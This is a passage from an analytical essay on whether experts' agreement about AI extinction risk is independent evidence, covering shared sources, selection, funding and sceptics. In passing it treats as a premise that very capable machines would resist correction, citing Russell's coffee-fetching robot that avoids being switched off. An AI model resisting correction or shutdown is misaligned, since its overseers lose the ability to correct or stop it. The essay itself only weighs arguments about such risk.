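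A critic could say people become worried by reading the same few authors. A defender could say the argument is good and persuades people who read it carefully. Or people who are already worried may go looking for the theory. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment might, if it gave the argument to randomly chosen researchers who had never seen it and gave others an equally polished argument with a known flaw. If both arguments persuaded the same number of people, their agreement would be weak evidence of either argument's quality.

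For Lackey, it also matters how people judged what they read. Russell knew Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's work and is capable of finding mistakes in it, so his decision that they had a point is some evidence that they did. Anyone who counts his acceptance must also count the experts who read the same argument and rejected it. Yann LeCun, for example, remained unconvinced after Russell's version was explained to him in public.

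Even agreement on a number can have a common source. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The same week, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knew how to estimate it. He seems to have been accepting a figure already under discussion. People also choose 10 per cent because it is round and means roughly "unlikely, but too likely to ignore". AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 10 per cent almost two years earlier, so they can't have copied Hubinger, but they may have chosen the number for the same reason.

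Selection can produce agreement even if nobody copies anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument, 50 find it convincing, and those 50 take jobs in AI safety. A survey of the field would then find that everyone in it is worried, but would miss the 950 who were unconvinced. In the autumn of 2026 Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. But Palisade acknowledges on its website that it approached people through its own contacts, that members of safety teams were over-represented, and that those who agreed to take part mostly had something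 to say.

Critics often mention shared funders. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies paid for by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. The reviews of passive smoking show the same pattern. Among AI researchers, at least in Bengio's case, the timing counts against the simple explanation that funders bought opinions, since Open Philanthropy's grant to his institute came six years before he became alarmed. Money probably has more effect on who can afford to work on the subject full-time, which is another form of selection.

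The companies pay people too. Mary Phuong, who appears in Palisade's series, told viewers to be suspicious of her because she works at Google DeepMind. It is unclear which way her salary would bias her, since a company can gain both by reassuring the public and by making its products sound powerful.

### Counting sources for each premise

A person can reach one premise of the argument independently and take another from someone else. Suppose a catastrophe requires only that very capable machines are coming and that such machines would resist correction. Someone gives the first premise a 50 per cent chance and the second 20 per cent, so the chance of both is 10 per cent if they are unrelated. Ten people then endorse both premises, and each independent endorsement doubles the odds. If all ten reached the first premise independently, it becomes almost certain. But if they all learned the second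 from one source, their agreement on it counts only once, and its odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, a probability of one third. The chance of both is then about 33 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent if the ten had been independent on both.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell probably all owe the premise about resistance to the same few writers. Their agreement that AI could be catastrophic is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among three people who had merely read Bostrom, but weaker than agreement among three people who had each worked out every step alone.

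### Sceptics

The same discount applies to people who think the danger is negligible. Some of them learned this from a supervisor, and if ten former students dismiss the danger because their professor did, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the professor's own opinion. If many researchers learned not to worry from the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, their number is poor evidence that they are right. The least worried experts in Field's study tended to know least about the arguments, which suggests that some of them had never examined the case they rejected. Still, a busy researcher may reasonably decide that a claim isn't worth studying, as most of us do with astrology.

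Writers who cite the genealogy also share a source. Werdmuller's and Downes's posts about the movements' racist foundations both draw on it, so they don't count as independent support. Maréchal and Sammons are further apart politically, but their agreement that Silicon Valley has something like a cult carries little weight because both were using an acronym that Torres invented.

Goldman says he would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders. Either side in the AI debate could cast the other as the creationists, but to justify the comparison it would have to show which side more often checks what its leaders say and changes its mind as a result. Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute and Garfinkel's advice to defer less to Yudkowsky show that people in or near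 the movements sometimes do this, but not how often.

### Arguments that anyone can check

Shared origins do not weaken an argument that a reader can check. The number of people who accept Russell's calculation about the robot that fetches coffee does not affect whether it is correct. A reader who has checked the calculation should give less weight to the agreement of people who believe the conclusion because of it, since counting them as further evidence would use the same reasons twice. A skilled critic who had searched hard for a flaw and found none would still add some evidence.

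Much of the case for concern, however, depends on things nobody can calculate, such as how soon machines will surpass people or how likely a real system is to behave like Russell's robot outside an experiment. To assess an overall figure such as 10 per cent, most readers have little to go on except other people's judgements, so it matters a great deal whether those judgements are independent.
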